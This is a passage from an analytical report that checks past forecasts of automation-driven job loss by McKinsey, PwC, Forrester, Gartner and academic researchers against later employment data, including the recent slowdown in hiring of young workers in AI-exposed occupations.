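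The 2017 estimate for language, 2043 or later, was at least 17 years too late, since current AI systems draft and interpret ordinary office documents at least as well as the best quarter of the people who do that work. The estimate for creativity is more debatable because there is no agreed way of ranking people by it. MGI moved its dates by two decades after only six years, so a user of the 2017 model should have treated any date it produced as uncertain by at least two decades.

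### Why the technical potential seemed to fall

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) changed its headline estimate of technical potential much less than its dates. The estimate was about half of all work activities worldwide in 2017, 57% of US working hours in November 2025, and 58% for ten European countries in May 2026. MGI has also used a range of 60% to 70%, and a reader who saw that range before the 57% figure could easily conclude that MGI had lowered its view of AI's capabilities.

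The figures come from different scenarios. In a note to a chart of European and American hours, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) explains that the hours represent "the late scenario of expert estimates", and that the range of 60% to 70% is the early scenario for the world as a whole. MGI's experts presumably disagree about whether machines already match people at some abilities, and the late scenario uses the more cautious estimates.

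Experts disagree even about what existing technology can do, an estimate that should need no scenarios because it describes the present. Part of the gap between 57% and 70% may reflect differences between American work and work elsewhere. The gap is larger than the rise of about seven percentage points since 2017, so we cannot tell from the headline figures alone how much the potential for automation grew over those years.

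MGI published the European estimate in May 2026 and described it as what is feasible "today", but the notes to its charts date the assessment to 2024. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, have become far more capable since then. The 44% of US work hours that MGI assigned to agents is therefore probably too low for the end of 2026. The 13% it assigned to robots may be more accurate.

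### Office work moves to the top of the ranking

The errors about language and creativity also affected which workers looked vulnerable. PwC had estimated that 12% of British graduates' jobs were at high risk, compared with 46% for people with the least schooling. In the McKinsey Global Institute's recent ranking, however, pay is almost unrelated to how automatable a job is. The occupations it rates as most automatable employ about 40% of American workers and pay an average of $70,000 a year, while those it rates as least automatable employ about a third and pay $71,000.

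The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) classifies most of the highly automatable occupations as "agent-centric", meaning that software could do most of the work. Its examples are secretaries, accountants and software developers. Its examples of the least automatable occupations include janitors and registered nurses. MGI also ranks skills by how much automation could change them over the next five years, and expects accounting and coding to change most and negotiation and coaching least.

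This is only partly a reversal. The new ranking adds well-paid office workers to the exposed group without removing all the badly paid manual ones. Software developers moved from the safe end to the exposed end, and cleaners, who had scored just below the cut-off for high risk in 2013, moved to the safe end. But Frey and Osborne had already rated secretaries and accountants as very likely to be automated, and MGI still counts drivers and machine operators, who earn about $42,000 on average, as highly automatable.

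The comparison with PwC is also inexact, because PwC counted jobs and MGI counted hours, and MGI's averages are for pay rather than education. But the occupations MGI names leave little doubt about the direction of the change, because its most automatable group now includes work done by graduates, such as writing software and preparing accounts.

PwC's method made this mistake hard to avoid. Its model learned from the 2013 labels that a degree protects a worker, when the protection existed because computers at the time handled language poorly. Better data about workers would not have helped, because the model contained no updatable information about machines.

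### Driverless vehicles

The forecasters made the opposite mistake with vehicles. Frey and Osborne took Google's prototype cars as evidence that computers could master driving in traffic, which economists had recently considered out of reach. PwC rated transport and storage as the large British sector most at risk from automation, but did not expect driverless vehicles until the mid-2030s. That date now looks fairly sensible, though industry experts expected them sooner.

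McKinsey has surveyed those experts about every two years since 2021. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports that the industry leaders surveyed in 2023 expected adoption two to three years later, on average, than respondents had in 2021. According to the transport news site Movemnt, 91 decision-makers answered the next survey, in January 2025. McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports that they put most dates another one to two years later.

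The table gives the dates for "Level 4" vehicles, which drive themselves without a human ready to take over, but only in certain areas or conditions. A robotaxi is a driverless taxi.

| Use | Expected in 2023 | Expected in January 2025 | Years away in 2023 | Years away in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale | 2029 | 2030 | 6 | 5 |
| City driving in private cars | 2030 | 2032 | 7 | 7 |
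| Fully autonomous lorries | 2031 | 2032 | 8 | 7 |

Across the three surveys, the expected dates slipped by three to five years in less than four years, so on average the experts thought the technology was about as far off in 2025 as it had been in 2021. The expected date for robotaxis slipped somewhat less than average. McKinsey's articles differ on how much less, because the first one gave the 2023 expectation as "by 2030", which would mean that the date did not move. For lorries, the first article gave a range of 2028 to 2031, and the later article compares the new date only with 2031.

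Respondents also changed their minds about what kind of car most people will own. In 2023, 52% expected the mass market to move towards cars that let the driver do something else for at least part of the journey. By 2025 that share had fallen to 39%, and the largest group, 49%, expected most private cars in 2035 to need a driver's constant supervision.

The World Economic Forum (2025) wrote that predictions of when autonomous vehicles would be deployed "have tended to be overly optimistic". *Here at Last*, an article for BCG by Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues (2026), describes early enthusiasm for robotaxis, then disillusionment as prominent companies left the field, and now a recovery as services open in more cities.

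Driverless taxi services have made a real recovery. By early 2026, passengers were taking more than 700,000 fully driverless rides a week, over 450,000 in the United States and over 250,000 in China, according to McKinsey. Europe had seen more than 35 pilot projects. The effect on employment must still have been small. If a full-time taxi driver completes about 100 trips a week, 700,000 rides would take about 7,000 drivers, and even ten times as many rides would replace only about 70,000.

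### Why driving took longer than language

This comparison is slightly unfair to the people who forecast driverless vehicles. The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) forecast when language technology would reach a given technical performance, while the surveys asked when vehicles would be in commercial use. Driverless taxis already meet the technical standard in several cities, and language models are still far from meeting the commercial one, since people still do most of the office work that MGI rates as automatable. MGI also writes that driving jobs could in theory be "almost fully automated", although the experts in McKinsey's vehicle survey do not expect driverless lorries to be viable until 2032. Both statements can be true, because MGI's leaves out cost and counts technology that has only worked in a laboratory.

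Part of the difference would remain even with matching definitions. In its 2023 survey, McKinsey attributed the delays to technical obstacles, shortages of capital and unfinished regulation. About 60% of respondents considered regulation the biggest bottleneck. In 2025, McKinsey found that high costs had become the main complaint, and estimates of the cost of developing autonomous lorries had risen by 50% to 60%. The estimates probably rose partly because it is expensive to handle rare situations on the road and to prove that the vehicle copes with them.

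Office software can be useful long before it is reliable. In one pilot described by the McKinsey Global Institute, a regional bank used AI agents to move old programs to new languages. The code was at best 70% accurate, but because developers checked the results, the bank still expected to save up to half of the human hours and planned to extend the project. A car that handled 70% of junctions correctly would still need a driver, so it would save no labour. Forecasters who ask only when a machine will match an average person miss this difference. They should also ask how much harm a mistake would do and whether somebody can catch it in time.

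### When two errors cancel

A forecaster who underestimated progress in language and overestimated progress in driving might still predict total employment correctly. In a hypothetical economy with 100 hours of work, 35 are physical and 65 are at a desk, which is close to the American split. The forecaster expects machines to take over 15 hours, mostly physical.

| | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
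|---|---|---|---|
| Physical hours taken over | 9 | 2 | +7 |
| Desk hours taken over | 6 | 13 | −7 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The total is exactly right, but a government that had used the forecast to retrain lorry drivers as bookkeepers would have moved them from jobs that survived into jobs that disappeared.

Errors about capability and adoption can also cancel out. In a simplified version of MGI's 2017 midpoint, machines could do half of all work and employers would use 30% of that potential by 2030, displacing 15% of hours. If machines could do 75% of the work but employers used only 20% of that potential, the result would again be 15%. Slow adoption is common. Cloud computing had been widely available since the mid-2000s, yet according to MGI only about 20% of companies relied on it for most of their software in 2023. But if employers eventually used 30% of the larger potential, displacement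 would rise to 22.5%, and a forecast that had looked accurate in 2030 would be a poor guide to later years.

A correct forecast of the technology does not guarantee a correct forecast of jobs. AI has become much better at analysing medical images, yet employment of American radiologists grew by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024, according to the McKinsey Global Institute. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has deployed hundreds of AI models for image analysis and has increased its radiology staff by more than 50% since 2016.

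A national total is weak evidence of whether a forecaster understood the technology, because an overestimate for lorry drivers can cancel out an underestimate for programmers. Results for single occupations are a harder test.

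## What happened to the jobs rated at high risk

Most occupations that researchers rated as easy to automate kept adding jobs through the 2010s, but more slowly than other occupations. The ratings therefore had some predictive value, although an older, simpler measure of routine work predicted American employment better. Since late 2022, the clearest warning sign has been among young people starting out in occupations such as software development, which researchers had earlier rated as safe.

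### Seven years in 21 countries

In the broadest test, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, OECD researchers Georgieff and Milanez followed 38 groups of occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. They used the OECD's own risk estimates, which put 14% of jobs at high risk. That share ranged from 1% among chief executives and senior officials to 50% among food preparation assistants.

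Employment rose in all 21 countries covered by the OECD study *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), with increases ranging from 3.3% in Finland to 23.5% in Ireland, according to a policy brief on the study. The researchers ranked occupations by risk and split the list in half to test whether the risk estimates had predicted changes in employment. Employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half and 18% in the safer half. In 2019 the riskier occupations therefore had about 10% fewer jobs than they would have had if they had grown as fast as the safer ones.

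The OECD calls the riskier half of occupations "high risk", which is much looser than the usual cut-off of 70%. Most workers in that group scored below 70%, since food preparation assistants were the only occupation in which at least half of workers scored above it. The averages also give every occupation the same weight regardless of how many people it employs, so the gap in actual jobs may have been larger or smaller.

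The ranking was badly wrong for some occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk but the second-fastest growth, behind information technology professionals, whose numbers rose by 51%. Assemblers, third on the risk list, also grew faster than average. Six occupations shrank, led by a residual group of clerical workers, which fell by 13.5%. The OECD describes all six as high-risk, but its chart ranks one of them, sales workers, 20th of the 38 occupations, just inside the safer half.

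Employment grew no more slowly in countries with a larger share of jobs at high risk. Slovakia, where about 35% of jobs were at high risk, had faster employment growth than average on the study's measure, and Norway, with 6.5%, had slower growth. The researchers still found no link between higher risk and slower growth after they allowed for differences in wealth, taxes, regulation and labour market institutions. They also found signs that productivity had grown faster in the countries with more jobs at risk. Automation may have lowered prices there and so raised demand, which would have created jobs to replace those lost. But the sample included only 21 countries, so a modest effect of automation on national employment could easily go undetected.

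These results rule out mass job loss in rich countries before 2020, but not substantial displacement.

### What else could explain the gap

The gap of 12 percentage points between the two halves does not measure the effect of automation, because part of it comes from job growth in the safer half. When employers hire more programmers, for example, the gap widens even if no machine has replaced anyone in the riskier half.

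Changes in the supply of workers could also produce a gap. In 2012, 74% of workers with little schooling were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. Over the next seven years, the share of the working-age population with little schooling fell by about four percentage points. This would have made the riskier jobs harder to fill even if technology had not changed. According to the OECD, the employment rate of workers with little schooling held up because their number fell in line with demand. But the figures would look the same if the supply of workers had shrunk first and employers had bought machines because they couldn't recruit.

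Changes in job stability give a little more support to automation as a cause. Workers' time with their current employer, adjusted for age, fell more in occupations at higher risk of automation, particularly among older workers. The effect was small, at about one month over seven years for each additional ten percentage points of risk.

The OECD published its risk estimates in 2018, six years into the seven-year period. They drew on a 2012 survey, but the study mostly checked how well the estimates fitted recent history, which is easier than predicting the future.

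### Occupations that writers singled out

Writers on automation often argue from examples, such as the lorry driver or the cashier. In a 2022 review for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel collected 27 occupations that prominent works had named as vulnerable. In 2008, 31 million Americans worked in these occupations, about a fifth of total employment. Handel divided them into ten for which robots and AI were the main technological threat, such as lorry drivers, cleaners and interpreters, and seventeen that earlier computing had probably already affected, such as cashiers, programmers and telemarketers.

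| Growth in US jobs | 1999–2009 | 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten occupations threatened mainly by robots and AI | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Seventeen also affected by earlier computing | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| All 27 | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| All occupations | 10.5% | 6.6% |

Job growth in the first row sped up while American job growth as a whole slowed down. If robots and AI had begun to destroy jobs on a large scale, growth in that row should have slowed too. The number of interpreters and translators rose by 49% between 2008 and 2018, even as translation software improved. The comparison between the decades is slightly rough because the two columns come from different data series and the later one includes the self-employed.

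Growth in the second group slowed, and a few of its occupations shrank sharply. Telemarketing lost 51% of its jobs between 2008 and 2018, and computer programming lost 41%. Both had lost about a third of their jobs in the earlier decade. Some of the programmers may only have changed titles, since the number of application developers rose by 83%.

Handel also calculated how often occupations shrink as fast as the alarming forecasts seem to require. Occupations that lost more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018 shed 4.4 million in total, or 3.8% of all jobs in 1999. Most of the biggest losses were in occupations that older technology had been shrinking for decades. The number of typists fell by 80% and the number of switchboard operators by 71%. Handel compared the 3.8% with Frey and Osborne's 47%, making the same mistake as ITIF. But the historical rate is still a useful baseline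 for forecasts that do predict job losses on that scale.

The review has two weaknesses as a test of the forecasts. Writers choose examples because they are vivid, so the 27 occupations may not represent those that models rated as risky. The data also end in 2018, before AI could hold a useful conversation. The number of customer service representatives grew by 32% in the decade to 2018, but this growth is almost no guide to their prospects in 2026.

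### A simpler measure predicted better

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, checked whether Frey and Osborne's scores were more useful than the approach economists had used before. The older approach sorts occupations by whether the work is routine, meaning that a worker could follow explicit rules, and by whether it is mainly mental or manual. This gives four groups, and the theory predicts that computers will reduce employment in the two routine ones.

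Coelli and Borland tested how well automation risk scores explained changes in employment across 701 American occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. They deliberately made the test easy, since the scores only had to show some relationship with actual employment.

| Information used to explain job growth | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Whether the occupation scored 70% or more | 1.2% |
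| The exact Frey and Osborne score | 2.4% |
| The four routine and non-routine groups | 8.2% |
| The four groups and the exact score | 8.4% |

Occupations with higher scores did grow more slowly. Over the five years, an occupation with a score of 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less than one with a score of 0. But once Coelli and Borland took account of the four groups, the difference fell to 2.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They got a similar result with a different index of routine work, so the scores added almost no information about growth beyond how routine a job was.

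Nearly all the advantage of the older measure came from routine mental work, which covers office and sales jobs. That group grew by about 1%, while each of the other three grew by 11% to 12%. Routine manual work grew about as much as the non-routine groups, which the theory did not predict.

The scores probably did badly because they rated too much physical work as easy to automate. Frey and Osborne had described dexterity as a barrier to automation, but Coelli and Borland found that occupations requiring more manual dexterity tended to have higher risk scores. The experts' labels for the original 70 occupations showed no link between dexterity and low risk, so they gave the model no basis for lowering the scores of jobs that require dexterity. For example, personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people at home, had a high risk score, but their number rose from 1.14 million to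 more than 2 million in five years.

As a group, the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% for the others. As in the OECD result, the risky jobs grew more slowly but did not decline overall. Five years is a short test of a forecast that allowed "a decade or two". All of these measures did poorly, since even the best explained less than 10% of the variation. A government would have needed much more than a technology score to predict which occupations would shrink by 2018.

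The older measure may not remain the better predictor. It is based on the assumption that computers need explicit rules, which language models don't. If AI now takes over non-routine mental work, a ranking based on routine tasks will not predict it.

### PwC's British sectors

PwC's 2017 estimates for British industries extend to the early 2030s, but they are detailed enough for an interim check. PwC gave the number of high-risk jobs in each sector and the percentage of the sector's jobs they represented, so dividing the number by the percentage gives the sector's total jobs in 2016. The last column below shows how many jobs would remain at the end of 2026 if all the high-risk jobs disappeared at an even pace from 2016 to 2032 and none were replaced.

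| Sector | Jobs in 2016 | High-risk jobs | Jobs left at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail | 5.1 million | 2.25 million | 3.7 million |
| Manufacturing | 2.6 million | 1.22 million | 1.9 million |
| Transport and storage | 1.7 million | 0.95 million | 1.1 million |

On this path, the sectors would by now have shrunk by 28%, 29% and 35%. Many readers took the table as a forecast of job losses, and if that forecast were right, official job counts would show these declines. A sector that had stayed near its 2016 size would contradict the forecast without disproving PwC's estimate of the risk.

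Sector totals are an imprecise test of these forecasts. When shoppers move online, retail loses jobs and transport and storage gains them, even if nobody automates anything. It would be more informative to check whether occupations with high risk scores shrank relative to others in the same sector.

### Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

All of the employment data above end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Georgieff and Hyee (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and employment*, studied the effects of earlier AI by measuring how far occupations in 23 OECD countries relied on the abilities in which it had progressed most. They found no clear overall relationship between this exposure and employment growth from 2012 to 2019. More exposure went with faster employment growth in occupations that use computers heavily and, on weaker evidence, with slower growth in working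 hours in those that use them little.

The most closely watched study of the period since then is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for many American firms. It tracked between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could help with and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

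The study found no sign of widespread displacement among workers as a whole. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment among the exposed young workers was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed at the start). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

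The gap came from slower hiring rather than dismissals. Hiring of young workers fell more in exposed occupations than in others, while the rate at which they left their jobs fell at least as much. The researchers used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude model to estimate how AI is used in each occupation. They found the largest losses where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and no similar decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

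The study's headline figure rose six points over successive versions, from 13% to 16% and then 19%, partly because the method changed. The first two figures came from a statistical model that removed changes affecting a whole firm, while the 19% is a plain comparison of growth rates. By that plain comparison, the gap has widened by four points, from 15% in July 2025.

The economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their results give two good reasons to doubt that it did. Employment trends for young workers already differed between exposed and less exposed occupations before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Exposed occupations also employ more graduates. In a version of the comparison limited to firms with records back to 2018, the most exposed occupations fell 18 points behind the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced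 the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, and it was no longer statistically significant.

The education result has two plausible explanations, and payroll data alone aren't enough to tell which is right. Something other than AI may have hurt the market for new graduates, in which case the larger figure overstates AI's role. Or AI may reduce demand for the knowledge that degrees provide, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

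However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Exposed young workers had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a correction of a pandemic hiring boom. AI seems likely to have caused some of that fall, but nobody knows how much.

### Why other studies find nothing

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studied the whole American workforce and reached a more reassuring result. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the most vulnerable occupations should shrink. The researchers found general stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing at much the same pace as in the early years of the personal computer and the internet, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis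 is bigger than AI* (2025). A further Budget Lab analysis on 14 October 2026 still found no clear sign of an effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. If those groups had also grown by 10%, the sample would have had at most about 1.2% more jobs. A change of that size, spread over dozens of occupations and more than three years, would barely alter the national mix of occupations. The Budget Lab's method is suited to finding a large, general upheaval, and there hasn't been one.

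A study of recent graduates is harder to reconcile with the payroll data. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, to examine June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the market and AI use at work might by then have been common enough to affect them. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump from earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

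The two studies measure different things. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed in the survey, but doesn't appear as a programmer in the payroll records. A gap that has opened gradually since 2023 is also harder to detect by looking for a jump in one summer. Still, if AI had shut large numbers of graduates out of work, Fairlie and Wu should have seen it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in their sample had fallen by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses. It is therefore more likely that young people are finding different kinds of work than that their unemployment has risen sharply.

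The Current Population Survey represents the whole country but includes few people of any given age in any given occupation, so its estimates for narrow groups are imprecise. ADP's records are far larger, but the study's sample overrepresents big firms and workers in exposed occupations, and it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. The gap for young workers is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore probably too high for the country as a whole.

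Other studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes two of them. Eckhardt and Goldschlag analysed the same government survey and found that unemployment rose less for workers in more exposed occupations. Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements fell more steeply in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so the first part of the fall must have had another cause.

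Unemployment figures may miss AI's effects on jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that these effects may be showing up as slower hiring. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the current "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year. Whatever its cause, such a market is hardest on people who don't yet have a job. It could especially hurt exposed young workers, because more of them enter work at 22 or later, after a degree. If a general hiring freeze is the main cause of the gap, the gap should narrow once hiring recovers. If AI is the main cause, the gap should persist through a recovery and remain widest in the occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI.

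## Forecasts that set jobs lost against jobs created

An occupation can shrink while total employment grows. Some forecasters therefore estimate how many jobs automation will destroy and how many it will create, and publish the difference. The best-known forecasts of this kind come from Forrester, Gartner and PwC. Their figures for lost jobs are debatable and their figures for new jobs are weaker still, yet whether they forecast a net gain or loss depends on the new jobs.

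### How a net figure is made

In its 2017 forecast for the United States, Forrester first estimated the share of jobs that would be lost, which it put at 17%. According to Quartz, researchers divided the work in each occupation into physical tasks, intellectual tasks and customer service, then assumed a "cannibalization rate", the percentage of those tasks that automation would remove each year. Small differences in this rate compound. At 2% a year, automation removes 18% of the work in ten years, and at 3% it removes 26%.

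The estimate of new jobs is harder to follow. Quartz reported that Forrester assumed one new job, in fields such as software and maintenance, for every 15 lost. That would add only about 1% to employment, yet Forrester forecast a gain of 10%. The assumption came from an EY survey of entrepreneurs, 81% of whom said that investing in technology had enlarged their workforce, by 13% on average. Multiplying 81% by 13% gives 10.5%, so the survey may well be the source of the 10%. If so, Forrester applied the entrepreneurs' experience to the whole economy. Firms that grow after buying technology often take customers from firms that don't, and a survey of the growing firms misses the jobs lost at the others.

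The arithmetic of the balance is simple:

Net change = L × (r − 1)

If automation destroys 10 million jobs, creating 9 million new ones gives a net loss of 1 million, and creating 11 million gives a net gain of 1 million. A newspaper would report these as opposite forecasts, but they differ only in the number of jobs created, which nobody can estimate precisely enough to tell 9 million from 11 million.

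### Forrester's four forecasts

Forrester's *Robots, AI Will Replace 7% Of US Jobs By 2025* dates from about 2016. Forrester extended the forecast to 2027 in 2017, and to 2032 around 2022. The latest version, which Forrester (2026) announced on 13 January, covers only the five years to 2030.

| US forecast for | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Created per job lost | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16% | 9% | 0.56 | 7% |
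| 2027 | 24.7 million (17%) | 14.9 million (10%) | 0.60 | 9.8 million |
| 2032 | 11 million (7%) | over 9.6 million | 0.87 | under 1.5 million |
| 2030 | 10.4 million (6.1%) | not given | – | – |

Forrester's forecast of job losses fell from 17% of jobs to 7% and then to 6.1%. But the 7% covered ten years and the 6.1% covers five, so the expected pace of losses nearly doubled between the last two forecasts, from 1.1 million jobs a year to 2.1 million. Forrester now attributes half of the losses to generative AI, compared with 29% in a 2023 version. It also expects AI to strongly influence another 20% of jobs without replacing them, nearly four times the share it expected in 2023.

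Forrester also seems to have changed what it counts as a new job. Its examples in the 2025 forecast were robot monitors, data scientists and content curators, jobs that automation plausibly creates. In the 2032 forecast, it set the losses against growth in professional services, renewable energy and smart infrastructure. A new job installing solar panels offsets a lost clerical job in the national total, but automation did not create it. A broader definition may therefore explain part of the rise from 0.60 to 0.87 new jobs per lost job.

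Forrester's 2025 forecast gave two inconsistent figures for new jobs. It put them at 9% of American jobs, which was about 13 million at the time, but the same release predicted 8.9 million, or about 6%. With the smaller number, the net loss would have been nearly 10% instead of 7%. The 2017 release contrasted Forrester's net loss with "the 69 million that many pundits have predicted". That was 47% of American payroll jobs at the time, so the figure almost certainly came from Frey and Osborne, who had not predicted any such loss.

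The 2026 release has a similar problem, because Forrester described the same 10.4 million as both 6% of US jobs and 6% of US job losses. Only the first description fits, since 10.4 million is 6.1% of about 170 million, a reasonable total for US jobs if it includes the self-employed. For the second to be right, Americans would have to lose about 173 million jobs in five years, but at the June 2026 pace employers would lay off or discharge about 108 million people in that time. The trade press repeated the wrong description, as in ITPro's *A new study claims AI will destroy 10.4 million roles*.

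### The 2025 forecast against US employment

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 143.1 million payroll jobs in December 2015. A 7% fall by December 2025 would have left 133.1 million, but the bureau's revised figure for that month was 158.5 million.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Signed error | −25.4 million |
| Realised share | −154% |
| Skill against "no change" | −0.65 |

Employment rose by 10.8%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Counting from June 2016 gives almost the same result.

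That score is right for readers who expected total employment to fall. If Forrester instead meant only the effect of automation, and was right, the United States would have had about 10 million more jobs in December 2025 without automation, and employers would have struggled to fill them. In January 2026, 7.4 million Americans were unemployed and 5.8 million more wanted a job but were not looking for one. Filling the extra jobs would have taken three-quarters of these people. Higher wages or more immigration might have brought in others, and some people could have held two jobs, but a net loss to automation on this scale seems very unlikely.

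Forrester also expected office and administrative staff to be affected first. In October 2026, 16.2 million Americans did this kind of work, and their unemployment rate was 3.7%, slightly below the 3.9% for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. There is no sign of a large group of unemployed clerks, but the occupations may still have shrunk, since clerks who lose their jobs can retire or move into other work.

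Forrester's forecast for 2027, published in April 2017, is on course for a similar error. US payrolls rose from 146.2 million that month to 159.3 million in October 2026. To end 2027 with 9.8 million fewer jobs than in April 2017, the country would have to lose about 23 million in 14 months, more than the 21.9 million it lost at the start of the pandemic.

### Gartner: from one job in three to "jobs chaos"

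Gartner made a much bolder prediction in October 2014, when its head of research, Peter Sondergaard, told a conference in Orlando that one in three jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines by 2025" (Barajas, 2014, *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*). Silicon Republic's *The Interview* (2015) has a narrower version from four months later, in which a third of existing knowledge workers' jobs would disappear. Gartner (2014) left the one-in-three figure out of its own release from the conference. The release predicted that by 2018 digital businesses would need 50% fewer "business process workers" and drive a 500% increase in "digital jobs", but it did not define either group.

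Sondergaard gave a number and a date without hedging, so the prediction can be checked, and it was wrong. Sondergaard named no country, but a third of US payroll jobs in December 2015 was about 48 million. Total employment then rose by 15 million, so if those 48 million jobs had disappeared, about 63 million new ones would have had to appear in ten years. The narrower version was also wrong. Employment in professional and business services, which employs many knowledge workers, rose from 20.0 million in December 2015 to 22.3 million in October 2025.

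By 2017 Gartner had become optimistic. In November Gartner (2017) forecast that AI would eliminate 943,000 jobs and create 768,000 in 2018, but would eliminate 1.8 million and create 2.3 million in 2020. In December Gartner (2017) added that the gain would reach "two million net-new jobs in 2025". The balance turns positive because job creation triples between 2018 and 2020 while losses only double. Gartner's analyst Svetlana Sicular supported the forecast by arguing that many past innovations had caused temporary job losses followed by a recovery. This analogy might justify expecting an eventual recovery, but it doesn't support the 2020 date.

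Nobody can check these numbers even now. MIT Technology Review listed them as worldwide, but Gartner named no countries in either release. Gartner also did not define a job created by AI. A data scientist presumably counts, but it is unclear whether a nurse does if AI makes diagnosis cheaper and a hospital hires her to treat the extra patients. The two million could be the gain in 2025 alone or the total gain by then. No statistical office records whether a new job exists because of AI.

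The predicted changes are also too small to show up in employment totals. Gartner predicted a gain of half a million jobs for 2020, but US payrolls fell by 20.5 million in April of that year alone. Even in a calm year, employment statistics are not precise enough to detect a gain of that size. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later lowered its count of US jobs in December 2025 by about a million.

Gartner's forecasts for individual sectors are easier to check, at least in the United States. It expected demand for workers to grow continuously through 2019 in health care, education and the public sector, and expected manufacturing to suffer most. Between December 2017 and December 2019, US employment grew as Gartner expected in private education and health services, by 4.5%, and in government, by 1.5%. But manufacturing employment also grew, by 2.1%, while retail employment fell by 1.2%, so Gartner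 was wrong about which sector would suffer most.

The date when AI starts to create more jobs than it destroys has since moved. *AI Won't Cause a Jobs Apocalypse, but It Will Unleash Job Chaos* (Poitevin, Lovelock and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 2028–29, and Gartner (2026) puts it at 2028. The turning point was still about three years away in late 2025, as it had been in 2017. A net gain that begins in 2028 is hard to reconcile with one that had supposedly been growing since 2020, although Gartner could fairly argue that generative AI started a new cycle of losses and gains. According to Market Realist, Gartner considers AI's effect on global jobs neutral through 2026. This does not strictly refute the forecast of two million jobs, which would be less than 0.1% of the world's total.

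Gartner now expects "jobs chaos" rather than a "jobs apocalypse". Gartner (2025) predicts that employers will redesign, split or merge more than 32 million jobs a year from 2028–29. It also expects 150,000 jobs a day to change through training and another 70,000 a day to need redesign. The daily figures add up to 55 million a year over 250 working days or 80 million over 365 days, so they must measure something different from the 32 million. All these figures are forecasts of changes to jobs, not of job losses, and employment statistics can't test them.

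Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who presented both the 2017 and the 2025 forecasts, says in ITPro's *Gartner says AI won't create a 'jobs apocalypse'* that she expects AI to destroy more jobs than it creates in banking, insurance, government and education. In 2017 Gartner had expected steady growth in government and education, though only through 2019. National statistics cover all four sectors, so readers will be able to check whether they shrink, but it will still be hard to show that AI was the cause.

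### PwC's near-zero balance for Britain

PwC's *What will be the net impact of AI and related technologies* (2018) forecast that AI, robots, driverless vehicles and similar technologies would displace 7.0 million British jobs between 2017 and 2037 and create 7.2 million. The net gain of 169,000 is about 0.5 per cent of all jobs. PwC published its method in enough detail for anyone to repeat the calculation.

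To calculate job losses, PwC started with its estimate that 30% of British jobs were at high risk of automation. It assumed that employers would automate only two-thirds of these, or 20% of all jobs, because of cost, regulation and other obstacles.

For the gains, it used an income effect. AI makes products better or cheaper, people's real incomes rise, and their extra spending creates jobs. PwC calculated the size of this effect in three steps:

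1. It projected that British output would grow by 1.93% a year.
2. It attributed 46% of that growth, or 0.89% a year, to AI, based on its earlier estimate that AI could add about 10% to British GDP by 2030.
3. It assumed that jobs would grow at the same rate as the output due to AI. Over 20 years, 0.89% a year compounds to about 20%.

PwC's forecast losses of 20% and gains of 20% cancel out, but PwC did not assume that they would. It criticised a 2017 report on the United States by Oxford Economics and Cisco for assuming that the two effects were exactly equal. PwC's balance still depends heavily on its own choices, and the table varies only one of them, the share of high-risk jobs that employers automate.

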